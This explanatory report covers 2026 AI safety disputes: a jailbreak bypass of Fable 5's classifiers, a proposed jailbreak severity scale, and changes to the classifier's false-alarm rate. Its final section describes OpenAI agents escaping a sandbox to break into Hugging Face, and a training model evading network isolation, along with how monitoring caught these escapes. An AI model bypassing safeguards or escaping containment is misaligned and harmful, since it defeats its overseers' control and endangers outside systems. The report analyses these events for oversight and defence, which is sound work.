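Whether the new classifier was worth the extra false alarms for programmers depends on whether the government or Anthropic was right about the bypass. If the government was right, the classifier closed a dangerous gap. If Anthropic was right, the blocked requests were routine defensive work, and blocking them adds very little security because the system now sends them to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests.

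Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This verdict can fairly describe how hard most attacks are, but it can't mean that no attack works, because it also covers the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had bypassed. The verdict also reached the public through Anthropic, and Lutnick's own statements were less specific. He wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he based the withdrawal of the controls on an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks of a controlled product reaching people who should not have it.

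### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because the industry had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic therefore proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

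An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
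| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for instance if the developer has no quick remedy, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however broad or easy it is.

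Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate level 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's level can also rise without any change to the technique. If a confidential method appears online, its discoverability score goes from the lowest to the highest.

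If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would also be at level 0, because other public models could do the same things. The government would presumably give it a higher score for capability gain. A common scale would at least make that disagreement clear, but Anthropic has not named anyone in its draft to settle disagreements between assessors. Anthropic also designed the scale after the incident, and its own defence relies on the criterion that can end the scoring.

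Measuring the gain against existing tools also makes a jailbreak's rating depend on which other models are available. In the Reuters report, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and national security, asked how Washington would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker guardrails. If such a model became widely available, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be rated lower because an attacker would gain less from them. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but the ratings would fall even though the total danger had increased.

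Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak at the highest level of a severity scale, and has invited security researchers to submit new jailbreaks. At the end of November 2026, it still described the scale as an early draft.

### Fewer false alarms, and checks on who is asking

The safety margin was widest in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, including questions about laboratory results and symptoms, because Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic would otherwise have had to delay the whole release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

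On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related reroutings by about 85% in its tests. Its researchers had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. The 85% counts all reroutings, justified or not. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rates from before or after the change. The reduction clearly helps patients and students, but without those rates its effect on safety is harder to judge.

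Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still rerouted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5. Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem, because useful research can look just like preparation for harm. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If a vaccine developer and an attacker use the same words to ask how to grow a pathogen, no guard that checks only the request can tell them apart.

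What a safeguard allows can instead depend on who is asking. Anthropic started a programme that lets verified life scientists use some of its models with less restrictive biology safeguards. The US government had applied the same principle in June, when it let selected organisations use Mythos 5. Verification makes the provider's identity checks part of the safeguard, so a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account could get past it without a jailbreak.

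Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, released in September. It acknowledged that part of the drop came from a policy change that let users discover software vulnerabilities with the model, though not develop exploits for them. Three months earlier, much of the concern over Amazon's report had been about Fable 5 identifying vulnerabilities. Allowing that work reduces false alarms even if the classifier gets no better at telling attackers from defenders, so the 60% figure doesn't measure a gain in accuracy.

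### Agents that left their sandbox

Fable 5's classifiers mostly controlled what people were told, whereas OpenAI's main incidents of 2026 involved agents that took actions. Developers usually run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

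OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, concludes that sandboxing should not be the only means of containing highly capable models. Any single barrier can fail, and a second layer can then prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone in time to intervene. How much OpenAI can rely on each layer also changes during a model's life. OpenAI is least certain that a model will follow its rules during training, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring at that stage. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

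A model can't stay that isolated once people use it for practical work. OpenAI's employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, messages and code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same post. The company then depends more on the model's training and on controls over particular actions, which can work only on the actions they monitor.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This suggests that the team would have had ample time to step in. But OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident, so its developers already knew what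 kind of behaviour it had to detect. A replay also can't show what the agents would have done if someone had tried to stop them.

On 20 September, a model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This is better evidence than the replay because nobody staged the incident. However, it is a single success that OpenAI chose to describe, and an escape that its monitoring missed might never be reported.
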